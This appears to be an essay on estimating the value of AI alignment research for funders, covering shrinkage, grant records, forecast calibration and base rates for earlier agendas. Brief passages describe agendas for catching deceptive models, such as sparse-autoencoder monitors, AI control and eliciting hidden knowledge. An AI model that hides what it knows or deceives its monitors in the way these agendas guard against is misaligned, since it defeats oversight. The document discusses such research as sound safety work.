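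Unless returns decline, spreading money across several options usually does less good than funding the one with the highest estimate. In titotal's simulation of fifteen speculative charities, the charity with the highest estimate saved about 78 lives per million dollars on average. Dividing the money equally among the top three would save about 59, because charities with lower estimates are worse on average. The evaluator would be less disappointed despite saving fewer lives, because the lower estimates are less inflated.

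Splitting money among charities helps more when the funder doesn't know which estimates are unreliable. Suppose an evaluator compares nine of titotal's grounded charities, whose estimates have an error SD of 50, with one whose estimate has an error SD of 2,000, and she thinks all ten estimates are equally reliable. The charity with the unreliable estimate ranks first nearly half the time, and when it does, it is worth almost nothing on average. Funding only the top charity saves about 73 lives per million dollars, and splitting the money between the top two saves about 90. She would do better still to find out which estimate is unreliable and shrink it properly, which would save about 133.

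Variety can also benefit the field as a whole. Suppose 20 researchers each pursue a different agenda, each believes hers has a 50% chance of success, and the true chance is 5%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researchers instead corrected their estimates and all joined the agenda that looked slightly better than the others, the extra staff would have to raise its chance of success from 5% to 64% to match that. Overconfidence can therefore help the field by keeping researchers on their own agendas.

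None of this makes any one agenda more likely to succeed. If a funder pays for one of the 20, it still has a 5% chance of success, and she should use that figure when comparing it with her other options. To support variety, she can give more weight to an agenda whose assumptions differ from those of current work, without accepting its author's estimate of success.

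## Estimates and grant records for AI safety organisations

Michael Dickens, a donor choosing between causes, needed a single prior that covered cash transfers, animal advocacy and AI safety research. In *On Priors* (2016), he assumed that the values of charities follow a lognormal distribution. He set the median at the value of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and the SD at 0.5 in log10 units, the same SD as in the invented example of agendas A and B.

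His reference class was every program he might be tempted to support. He put GiveDirectly in the middle of it because, although he would never knowingly support anything worse, he expected many promising programs to disappoint. He called this choice "pretty arbitrary". He had looked for a measured spread in DCP2's cost-effectiveness figures, but they were few, possibly inaccurate and only about health.

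### From 10⁴⁰ to 225

The table shows Dickens's estimates as multiples of GiveDirectly's value, before and after shrinkage. The raw estimate for AI safety is so large because it counts everyone who might live in the far future.

| Program | Raw estimate | Error SD in log10 units | Adjusted, prior SD 0.5 | Adjusted, prior SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 11 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
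| Animal advocacy | 20,000 | 0.8 | 16 | 420 |
| AI safety | 10⁴⁰ | 2.0 | 225 | 100 million |

With a prior SD of 0.5, AI safety gets a shrinkage weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 0.06. Multiplying 40 by that weight gives 2.35, so the posterior median is 10 to the power 2.35, or about 225. The posterior mean is about 420.

Dickens chose the prior SD by checking its results against charities he knew well. He thought a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation was worth $6 to $8 to GiveDirectly, and an SD of 0.5 gave a result close to that range. But this check hardly limits the answer for AI safety, since a value of $6 implies an SD of 0.52 and an adjusted figure for AI safety of about 310, while $8 implies an SD of 0.77 and a figure of about 130,000.

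The calculation also fails the plausibility check that Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky suggested. If the prior and the error SD were both right, estimates would have an SD of about 2.1 in log10 units, which puts the AI safety estimate 19 SDs above the prior mean. At least one assumption must be badly wrong. The adjusted median would be 1.06 times GiveDirectly if the error SD were 20, but about 4 × 10³⁹ times GiveDirectly if the prior SD were 20, so the figure of 225 is not a usable estimate of the value of AI safety work.

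Dickens also tried a Pareto prior, which has a heavier tail than the lognormal. For very large estimates, a lognormal prior reduces the logarithm of the estimate by a fixed proportion, while a Pareto prior divides the estimate itself by a fixed factor. With a tail coefficient of 3, that factor is about 10²³, which leaves the estimate for AI safety at almost 10¹⁷ times that for GiveDirectly. He found this result implausible and kept the lognormal, while admitting that doing so "isn't great reasoning".

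Carl Shulman, who had also criticized Karnofsky's prior, objected that if a model's distribution is fixed, evidence that the distribution is wrong cannot correct it. Evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, for example, is a reason to expect larger effects from many kinds of action. He recommended mixing several priors and updating their weights as evidence comes in. Dickens replied that even a 10% weight on the Pareto would make high estimates much more credible. An estimate of 10⁴⁰ is so much more likely under the Pareto that this weight would bring the adjusted figure back to nearly 10¹⁷.

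Dickens caught one case of double shrinkage in his own work. He had first given AI safety an error SD of 4 and animal advocacy an error SD of 1, partly because such estimates usually turn out too high. He then realized that the prior already accounted for this and lowered both SDs. With the original SDs, AI safety would have scored about 4 and animal advocacy about 7, so the mistake would have reversed their ranking.

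### AI safety against animal advocacy

Dickens next built a fuller model, *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (2016), with a range for each input and new estimates for each cause. It estimated the value of animal advocacy at about 20,000 times the direct effects of GiveDirectly and that of AI safety research at about 10,000 times. Before shrinkage, the estimate for AI safety was about 100 times the one for animal advocacy. It was also much less certain, so shrinkage reduced it more, just as it reduced agenda A's estimate more than agenda B's. Dickens had expected AI safety to rank higher and changed his mind.

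Both figures were large mostly because of the prior. Dickens had used higher prior medians for some causes (10 for animal advocacy and 100 for effects on the far future), reasoning that groups neglected by powerful people are easier to help. When he set every median to 1, the figures fell by a factor of more than 80, to 240 and 119, but the ranking stayed the same.

Shulman had criticized this practice too. He pointed out that evidence of neglect escaped the discount because it was used to set the prior, while all other evidence went into the estimate. In the first model, the estimate's weight for AI safety was 0.06, so multiplying the prior median by 100 multiplies the result by 76, while multiplying the estimate by 100 multiplies the result by only 1.3. An advocate for alignment research could avoid the discount in the same way by arguing that research deserves a higher prior than direct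 aid. A funder should therefore demand at least as much evidence for a special prior as for a high estimate.

The ranking was less sensitive to the prior's spread. Dickens reported that AI safety overtook animal advocacy only when he raised the prior's SD to 3, which he considered far too wide, but he also wrote that changing the SD made no difference. Some inputs mattered more. Reducing the SD of his estimate of how much work AI safety requires from 1.7 to about 1 reversed the ranking, as did assuming that animal advocacy would not make people more likely to fill the universe with tiny happy minds.

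Shulman thought many of these inputs were wrong, some by orders of magnitude. For instance, the model gave a 40% chance to a future in which people settle many galaxies but leave nearly all the available energy unused and make no significant use of machine intelligence. Dickens agreed with most of the criticisms and said he would change the spreadsheet. He also found an arithmetic error in his estimate for a third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals. That option had ranked first, at 100,000 times GiveDirectly, but fell slightly below AI safety research after he corrected the error.

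The multiples comparing AI safety with GiveDirectly also leave out the long-run effects of cash transfers, which are about 1,000 times the direct effects in Dickens's model. Including them would reduce AI safety's advantage from a factor of 10,000 to about 10.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens reversed his earlier ranking and put the risk of human extinction, especially from AI, ahead of animal welfare. He wrote that he had mostly believed the case for work on this risk already but had let his dislike of the cause sway him. He did not attribute the change to a better prior. He also preferred AI policy to alignment research because he doubted that researchers would solve alignment in time.

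To compare policy with research, Dickens built a different kind of model, in which a donation matters only if it tips total spending past the cost of solving the problem. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research, but the ratio exceeded 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, and the advantage disappeared if the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to 50%. Dickens disclosed that he had chosen policy before building the model and would have changed the model if research had come out ahead, so the result is an explanation of his view rather than separate evidence for it. His priorities were mostly unchanged in 2025.

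### Open Philanthropy's discount on MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, heavily discounted the Agent Foundations agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) without using a formula. MIRI, a nonprofit, had worked on AI risk for longer than almost anyone else. The agenda was highly theoretical and included the problem of how a computer system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it lacks the time to prove.

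MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best recent work. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, reviewed the four results that were written up as papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. The fifth result was not yet written up, so two people reviewed it after hearing it presented. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about another 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

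The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of them didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

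MIRI had predicted the lukewarm reviews, telling Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is true, a poor review is about as likely for a valuable agenda as for a worthless one, and it should barely change a funder's mind. But ignoring the reviews would leave the funder at her prior, and would not justify accepting MIRI's own view of its work.

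Staff considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. They decided on $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

The grant was a third of the annual amount under consideration, but that fraction is not a shrinkage weight, because the grant's size also reflected other aims. Part of the money rewarded MIRI for drawing early attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and part paid for the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also hoped to support a wider range of approaches, and picked a sum that would signal interest without full endorsement. To learn from such a decision later, a funder needs to record her estimate of the research separately from the size of the grant.

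The staff also discounted their own verdict, noting that few people were qualified to judge the work and that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better, but he had also worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent papers partly to avoid judging work he might have contributed to.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which raised its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. One reason was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction" very positively. The advisers were still skeptical on balance, but staff were now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. They also worried less about the signal a large grant would send, since they had by then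 funded other groups in the field.

One enthusiastic expert can justify a larger grant if the funder is looking for rare successes, because successful and failed projects may both get mostly poor reviews. But the more experts funders consult, the more likely they are to find one who is enthusiastic by chance. Open Philanthropy had some protection against this because it judged reviewers by their reputation in the field, not by their verdicts. Funders can protect themselves further by deciding in advance how many experts to ask and counting all their answers.

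In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The growing grants show that Open Philanthropy became more willing to support MIRI, but whether the discount in 2016 was right depends on how the research turned out.

### Long-Term Future Fund grants after two years

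The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, some for work on AI risk. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 |
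| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 (13%) | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 (26%) | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. Sempere could not judge another six, which had received 36% of the money, so the true share could be as high as 74%. He also left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and including them widens the range to 39–79%. Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is below the 48% in his table but close to the 41% of the money that went to successful grants.

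Sempere was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he could find no results from it. When he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder could avoid misjudging such grants by requiring a short final report from each recipient.

Six of the 17 grants Sempere could judge did better than expected and six did worse, so there is no clear sign that the fund was too optimistic. This is weak evidence about the fund's forecasts, because the fund had not published numerical ones and Sempere worked mostly alone from brief online searches. He had to infer what each grant was supposed to achieve and then decide whether it had. If knowing the outcomes changed his idea of what to expect, the fund's errors would look smaller than they were.

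The review can provide a rough success rate for small, speculative grants, though these include projects outside alignment research, such as a meeting place for rationalists and effective altruists in Moscow. Sempere also found that people who had already done similar work did much better, so a funder should use a higher prior for such applicants. The review cannot be used to estimate an error variance, because it does not measure how far any grant's results differed from its forecast. A grant that did ten times as much good as expected would be in the same category as one that did slightly more good than expected.

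### How accurate Open Philanthropy's staff were

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical predictions in early 2016, and Prieto (2022) analyzed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 743 as true or false, and about half of those had come true.

The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. The main error was overconfidence in both directions, not simply optimism. Events given a chance above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them, and events given an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time.

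A straight line through the ten points of the calibration curve has a slope between 0.77 and 1.00, with 95% confidence. The slope is the shrinkage weight for these probabilities, and the prior is 50%, the share of predictions that come true. With a weight of 0.88, the middle of that range, a forecast of 90% becomes 85%. This correction is small compared with shrinkage of an agenda's estimated value, which can reduce it by a factor of 20 or more.

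The staff's forecasts were well calibrated but only weakly distinguished predictions that came true from those that didn't. The average Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.217. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. By Prieto's figures, the forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in outcomes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4. Staff had spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

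The staff had already kept most of their probabilities close enough to 50% to reflect how little they knew, so a funder who shrank the forecasts heavily because of that correlation would be shrinking them twice.

The record has several weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could choose easy questions or resolve ambiguous ones favorably. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, often because staff were waiting to see whether to renew the grant, so the scored ones may not be typical. Longer-range predictions were no less accurate, perhaps because staff avoided distant questions that seemed hard. The data also combine all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and vaccines, and calibration varied a lot between individuals, so a funder of alignment research cannot assume that her own calibration would be as good.

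### Meeting goals and reducing risk

Open Philanthropy's predictions were mostly about things staff could easily check, such as whether a grantee would hire certain people or whether a trusted expert would think its work was "very good". One example was an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's grant for more money and sooner than planned, so a prediction of renewal would have come true even though most of Open Philanthropy's advisers still doubted the research.

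A grant can meet its goals without making AI safer. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more widely, which he could not measure.

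Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of agendas eventually reduce the risk from AI, and that 80% of those agendas meet the goals of their first grant, as do 60% of the agendas that never help. Then 61% of first grants succeed, similar to the 65% among the Long-Term Future Fund grants that Sempere could judge. An agenda that meets its goals still has only a 6.6% chance of reducing the risk (0.05 × 0.8 / 0.61), less than two percentage points above the original 5%, because agendas that never help succeed nearly as often as those that do.

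A funder can still use these records for the first step of her estimate, the chance that the researchers deliver what they promised. If she used the success rate for grants as the chance that an agenda helps, she would overestimate that chance by a factor of 12 in this example. She needs other evidence for the later steps, such as whether the method works on larger models and whether AI developers adopt it.

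An alignment funder also needs numerical forecasts, like those GiveWell checked in its lookbacks, to measure the size of her errors. She could predict how many AI developers will use a method within three years, or how much it will reduce a certain kind of failure in unreleased models. If someone else scored those predictions, including the ones for grants she didn't renew, she would learn whether her estimates are typically off by a factor of two or a factor of ten.

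## Earlier alignment agendas as the reference class

The most obvious prior for a new alignment agenda is the success rate of earlier ones. To estimate that rate fairly, a funder needs a list of agendas compiled before their outcomes were known.

### A list from 2023

In 2023, a small group published an index of every current AI safety agenda it could find. The compilers included any agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. Most entries had a theory of change (the steps by which the work should make AI safer) and a guess at how many people were involved.

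A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* updated the list, moving agendas without public results that year into a separate section and those known to be inactive into a "graveyard". Arb Research published the third edition in December 2025.

The compilers acknowledge the list's weaknesses. They are not specialists in most of the work, they use only public information, and they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. They record what people are working on but warn that "activity is not the same as progress". They also call an agenda "an odd unit", since it can be larger than one team and a researcher can belong to several.

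### Ten agendas and three tests

The table follows ten agendas from 2023 and applies three tests to each.

- **Goal met:** the agenda has done what its theory of change promised.
- **Used by others:** groups other than the one that started it build their own research on one of its methods, even if no AI developer relies on it.
- **Still pursued:** somebody was working on it at the last point for which there is a record, which is 2024 for some agendas and later for others.

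The compilers do not grade agendas, so the verdicts here are rough and were made for this comparison. Another judge could reasonably change several of them.

| Agenda | What it set out to do | Goal met | Used by others | Still pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Develop a mathematical theory of idealized agents | No | No | Yes, but not at MIRI |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue so that people can judge answers they couldn't check alone | No | Yes | Yes |
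| Eliciting latent knowledge | Get a model to report what it knows even when it has a reason to hide it | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Split a model's internal activity into understandable parts and find deception among them | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI control | Use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | Make a model reason in readable English and supervise the reasoning | No | Doubtful | Yes, under another name |
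| Superalignment | Build and align an AI system that can do alignment research about as well as a person | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Cognitive emulation | Build AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike ways | No | No | Yes |
| Mild optimization | Build AI systems that settle for good enough instead of maximizing | No | No | Yes |
| Interactions between language models | Work up from experiments to a theory of groups of models | No | No | No |

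No agenda has met its goal, four clearly have a method that others use, and eight are clearly still active. An unmet goal often doesn't mean the agenda has failed, because most of these goals concern AI systems more capable than any that existed in 2023.

The high number of active agendas is also weak evidence, because an agenda can survive for years if one or two people like it and somebody pays them. Mild optimization, for example, has had the same one-sentence description in all three editions, and the compilers guessed in 2023 that two people worked on it. An agenda can also end because it loses funding.

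Superalignment was the hardest to code because the team failed as an organization while one of its ideas spread. In 2023 the team had about 30 people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The 2024 compilers put only the name "OpenAI Superalignment Team" in the graveyard and still listed the agenda as active. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team, that its leaders had left, and that one of them said the company had broken that promise. One of the compilers replied that the work continued elsewhere at OpenAI and in the wider field, and the reader accepted this. Arb Research found no named successor at OpenAI a year later. But researchers at other organizations had taken up one of the team's methods, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

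Externalized reasoning oversight was an Anthropic project in 2023, and the 2024 edition lists it among agendas with no public results. The 2025 edition has a large entry on monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), which has almost the same aim. The original project may deserve credit for this, or the idea may have become obvious once AI developers began selling models that reason at length in September 2024.

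Eliciting latent knowledge is a doubtful case because other researchers took up the problem more than the proposed solutions. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit most associated with it, moved on to a mathematical theory of how to explain a neural network's behavior. By 2025 many others were trying to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity using different methods.

The choice of these ten agendas also introduces a bias. Six had their own entries in 2023. The other four (agent foundations, debate, latent knowledge and sparse autoencoders) were parts of broader entries and are in the table because they are well known. Two of those four pass the test of use by others, compared with two of the six. Including agendas because they are well known would tend to produce a difference in that direction, though the numbers are too small to prove anything. A funder building a real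 prior should have at least two people separately code every entry on the 2023 list.

### Sparse autoencoders

Work on sparse autoencoders is an example of how an agenda can spread quickly among researchers without having been shown to achieve its goal. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number tends to respond to many unrelated things, so reading the numbers directly reveals little.

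A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. In the basic version, researchers train the autoencoder to minimize

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

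where no f can be negative. The λ term penalizes every active feature, so most of the f's end up at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active features but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name the concept it stands for. They hope that some features will correspond to deception or other bad behavior, so that a monitor could watch for them.

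In 2023 this work was part of a more ambitious agenda, and the compilers guessed that about 80 people were working on it. Researchers aimed to work out every algorithm inside a model, determine whether the model would do bad things, and delete or edit it if so. The compilers listed the discovery of features with a single meaning as one of the year's results. They thought researchers were well on the way to confirming the underlying hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in their activations.

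By the next year, sparse autoencoders had their own entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, which listed between 10 and 50 people and more than a dozen results. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were working on them. The review also noted that most such interpretability work no longer sought a complete account of a model's algorithms, but aimed for descriptions good enough to root out problems such as deception. The 2023 goal would therefore be a harder test of success than the 2024 goal.

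Many of the 2024 results improved sparse autoencoders by changing their design, training them on larger models or evaluating them better. This counts as use by others, but it is partly circular, because researchers were adopting the tool to study it. It would be a better sign of success if people who need to catch a deceptive model chose sparse autoencoders over the alternatives.

For an autoencoder's features to be useful for detecting deception, they would have to match concepts the model actually uses, deception would have to be among those concepts, and a monitor that watched for it would have to outperform simpler ones. Reconstructing the model's activity accurately would not be enough. Critics cited in the 2024 edition doubted that the earlier conditions were met. Some found that the features depend heavily on the texts used to train the autoencoder, and others questioned whether a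 model's activity consists of such features.

The 2025 edition describes the purpose of sparse autoencoders in almost the same words as before. It also lists several other approaches to the same problem, including direct detectors for lies and comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. If one of these catches deception reliably, interpretability will have succeeded even if sparse autoencoders have failed. A funder therefore has to decide whether to forecast the success of the method or of the field. The field is more likely to succeed because it needs only one method to work.

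Opinions of interpretability still differed in 2026. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI and now researches agent foundations, praised the early work of Anthropic's interpretability team in *What just happened?* (2026), his retrospective on the past decade. He especially praised what the team did before it turned to sparse autoencoders. One of his readers thought interpretability had become surprisingly good in the previous two or three years.

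### Two successes in twelve

To turn a record like this into a prior, a funder can start from a beta distribution, the curve for success rates used earlier for partial pooling. A common choice when she knows little is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the record. With s successes among n agendas, the expected success rate is

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Suppose 2 of 12 earlier agendas succeeded (these counts are invented). Adding half a success and half a failure as the prior gives an estimate of 2.5/13, or 19%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 44%. The prior's exact form matters little here, since adding a whole success and a whole failure instead would give 3/14, or 21%.

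Now suppose experts are strongly enthusiastic about the new agenda. If they were equally enthusiastic about 60% of the earlier successes and 40% of the failures, enthusiasm is 1.5 times as common among successes. The odds of success then rise from 0.238 (2.5/10.5) to 0.238 × 1.5 = 0.357, a probability of 26%.

The ratio of 1.5 is also invented, and it may be too high. The experts who judged pairs of machine-learning ideas did no better than chance, which would make the ratio about 1. To estimate it, the funder would need opinions that experts recorded before the outcomes, since people remember having liked the winners. She also can't count the enthusiasm again if it is the reason she is considering the agenda. The shallow reviews list published critiques for many agendas, but the most criticized ones tend to be the largest. Small agendas often have none, which may only mean that few people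 have looked at them.

The definition of success matters much more than expert opinion. The next table uses the same twelve invented agendas and applies the ratio of 1.5 in each row.

| What counts as success | Successes among 12 | Estimated success rate | With expert enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers use the method, and tests show that it makes their systems safer | 0 | 4% | 6% |
| AI developers use the method | 2 | 19% | 26% |
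| Other researchers use the method | 5 | 42% | 52% |

The success rate is 11 times as high under the loosest test as under the strictest. The ten coded agendas show a similar spread. None met its goal, so the estimated success rate on that test is 5% (0.5/11, after adding half a success and half a failure to the counts). Four have methods that others use, so the estimate on that test is 41%, or 59% if the two doubtful cases are counted.

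When a record contains no successes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. With 0 successes in 12, adding half a success and half a failure gives an estimate of 4%, while adding one of each gives 7%. The funder can tell that the rate is probably low, but to estimate how low, she needs data from a broader class, such as the medical claims that reached patients 5% of the time.

### Missing, renamed and unfinished agendas

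The 2023 list includes only agendas that were still alive. Its compilers remarked that the field's active agendas had changed completely over the previous five years, so most of those from 2018 had already dropped out. If five agendas had failed before the list was made in the invented example, the record would be 2 in 17 and the estimate would fall from 19% to 14%. Ngo recalls three proposals from around 2018 for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided: debate, iterated amplification (combining many copies of a safe but limited model into a more capable system) and recursive reward modeling (using AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems). He thinks only debate has produced substantial theoretical results.

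The published record omits results that researchers chose to withhold. In the comments on Ngo's post, a commenter named Jan described an early 2023 retreat held by the Alignment of Complex Systems group, whose study of interacting language models is the one inactive agenda in the table. The group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, but decided not to write them up because they might speed up AI development. It later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Jan argued that a less careful version of the group might have become larger and more famous, though he did not say this was why the language-model work ended. Still, a funder who counts only published results will undervalue groups that withhold work for safety reasons.

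Name changes make it easy to count an agenda twice or miss it. Cognitive emulation became "cognitive software" in 2024. Shard theory, which models an agent's values as many separate influences, continued as "descendants", mostly experiments on neural networks. Two agendas for keeping AI systems' actions within formally verified limits merged into a larger one called guaranteed safe AI.

Miscounting a success changes the estimate more than miscounting a failure. If the two invented successes were one idea under two names, the record would be 1 success in 11 agendas and the estimate would be 12.5%. If one failed agenda came back under a new name and failed again, counting it twice would make the record 2 in 13 and the estimate 18%.

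Unfinished agendas are a larger problem. Suppose that of the twelve agendas, two succeeded, four were abandoned and six are still in progress. Counting the six as failures gives 2.5/13, or 19%, and leaving them out gives 2.5/7, or 36%. Leaving them out is usually wrong, because it treats the agendas that finished early as typical of the rest. If the funder thinks each of the six still has a 10% chance of succeeding, she should add 0.6 expected successes, which gives 3.1/13, or 24%.

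She can avoid most of the difficulty by asking about a fixed period. If she needs results within five years, she can check where each earlier agenda stood five years after it began, and count any still in progress as having failed to deliver in time, whatever happens later. But this limits her to agendas that are at least five years old, which are the least like current work.

### When the AI systems change

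Older agendas often depended on guesses about how advanced AI would work. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the few people there who thought seriously about human-level AI expected it to need some kind of body. One team trained AI systems to control characters in virtual worlds, and in 2019 Ngo and two colleagues on the safety team worked on getting such characters to follow instructions. Language models soon overtook this approach. An alignment agenda designed for these characters could have failed because its method was bad or because nobody went on to build AI that way. Only the first kind of failure counts against a similar method today.

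The problem has continued with language models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warned that the safety properties people saw in these models might not last, because they depended on relatively little reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on written reasoning that was at least partly faithful. An agenda that relies on readable reasoning could do well for two years and then fail after a change in training. New agendas also appear that nobody could have listed earlier. By 2025, researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, and a line of work grew out of this finding.

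The funder can count each old agenda as less than a full case. If she thinks the twelve agendas are only half as informative as current ones would be, she can enter them as 1 success in 6. The estimate is then 1.5/7, or 21%, close to the original 19%, but the 95% interval widens from 4–44% to about 2–56%. This discount is appropriate when she doubts that the old cases are relevant but doesn't know whether they make the estimate too high or too low. If she knows why an agenda failed and the reason no longer applies, she should leave that case out. She should then check the successes just as carefully, because they may also have depended on conditions that no longer hold.

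### The most widely adopted method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is by far the most widely used alignment method. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on RLHF and related ways of adjusting a model's output. The compilers left RLHF out of the ten agendas because they treat it as standard practice, so the record lacks the clearest case of adoption.

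According to Ngo, alignment researchers at OpenAI justified RLHF as a step toward supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge. He writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Instead, RLHF helped turn language models into useful products. People preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. ChatGPT followed, and the investment it attracted sped up AI development. Ngo concludes that a community that set out to advance safety faster than capabilities did the reverse.

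Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, disputes its importance. He argues that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding RLHF back would have hidden what language models could do and led to more abrupt progress later. Ngo answers the first argument with the comparison between the small and large models. Beth Barnes, an AI evaluation researcher, thinks that comparison probably overstates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please the raters. Ngo answers the second argument by saying that people used the same reasoning to defend speeding up nearly every part of AI development, which left nothing to slow it down later.

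Ngo's warning about an argument that can excuse almost anything is fair, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about RLHF, since neither man can observe what would have happened without RLHF. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He claims more firmly that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power. A funder can take that claim seriously when choosing whom to fund and still be uncertain about the value of RLHF.

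Some of Ngo's readers interpreted the same record differently. One suggested that advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment, in which case the poor ratio does not show that anyone chose badly. Others questioned his preference for agent foundations. One thought intelligence might be too complicated for a simple, powerful theory like those in physics. Another, who had contributed to agent foundations early on, enjoyed the work but saw little connection to the AI systems now being built.

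Ngo works on agent foundations, so his judgment of the field is not independent, although he was dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. He judges RLHF mainly by its consequences and agent foundations mainly by the understanding it might produce. A funder should apply the same test to both. Others use RLHF but not agent foundations, and neither has passed tests showing that the most advanced systems are safe.

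Ngo also credits Christiano with correctly predicting that AI would advance gradually and without fundamental new insights into intelligence, but thinks people wrongly took those predictions as support for OpenAI's research. If someone forecasts AI progress well, their views on when a problem will arise deserve more weight, but their forecasts are little evidence that their method will solve it.

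### The value of a success

The funder has to pair each success rate with the value of the same kind of success. Suppose, with invented values, that a method proven to make AI systems safer is worth 100, and one that other researchers use without such proof is worth 2. With expert enthusiasm, the strict success rate in the earlier table was about 5.7% and the loose one about 52.4%. The loose rate includes the strict successes, so the expected value is

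5.7% × 100 + (52.4% − 5.7%) × 2 = 6.6

If she multiplied the loose success rate by the value of a proven method, she would get 52, which is about eight times too high. This mistake is easy to make because a proposal can truthfully say that half of similar agendas produced widely used methods, and then describe the value of solving the problem completely.

Partial success can also do harm, as Ngo suspects it did with RLHF. If a method that spreads without making AI safer does 2 units of harm, the expected value falls from 6.6 to 4.7. If it does more than about 12 units of harm, the agenda does more harm than good on average, despite its 6% chance of producing something worth 100.
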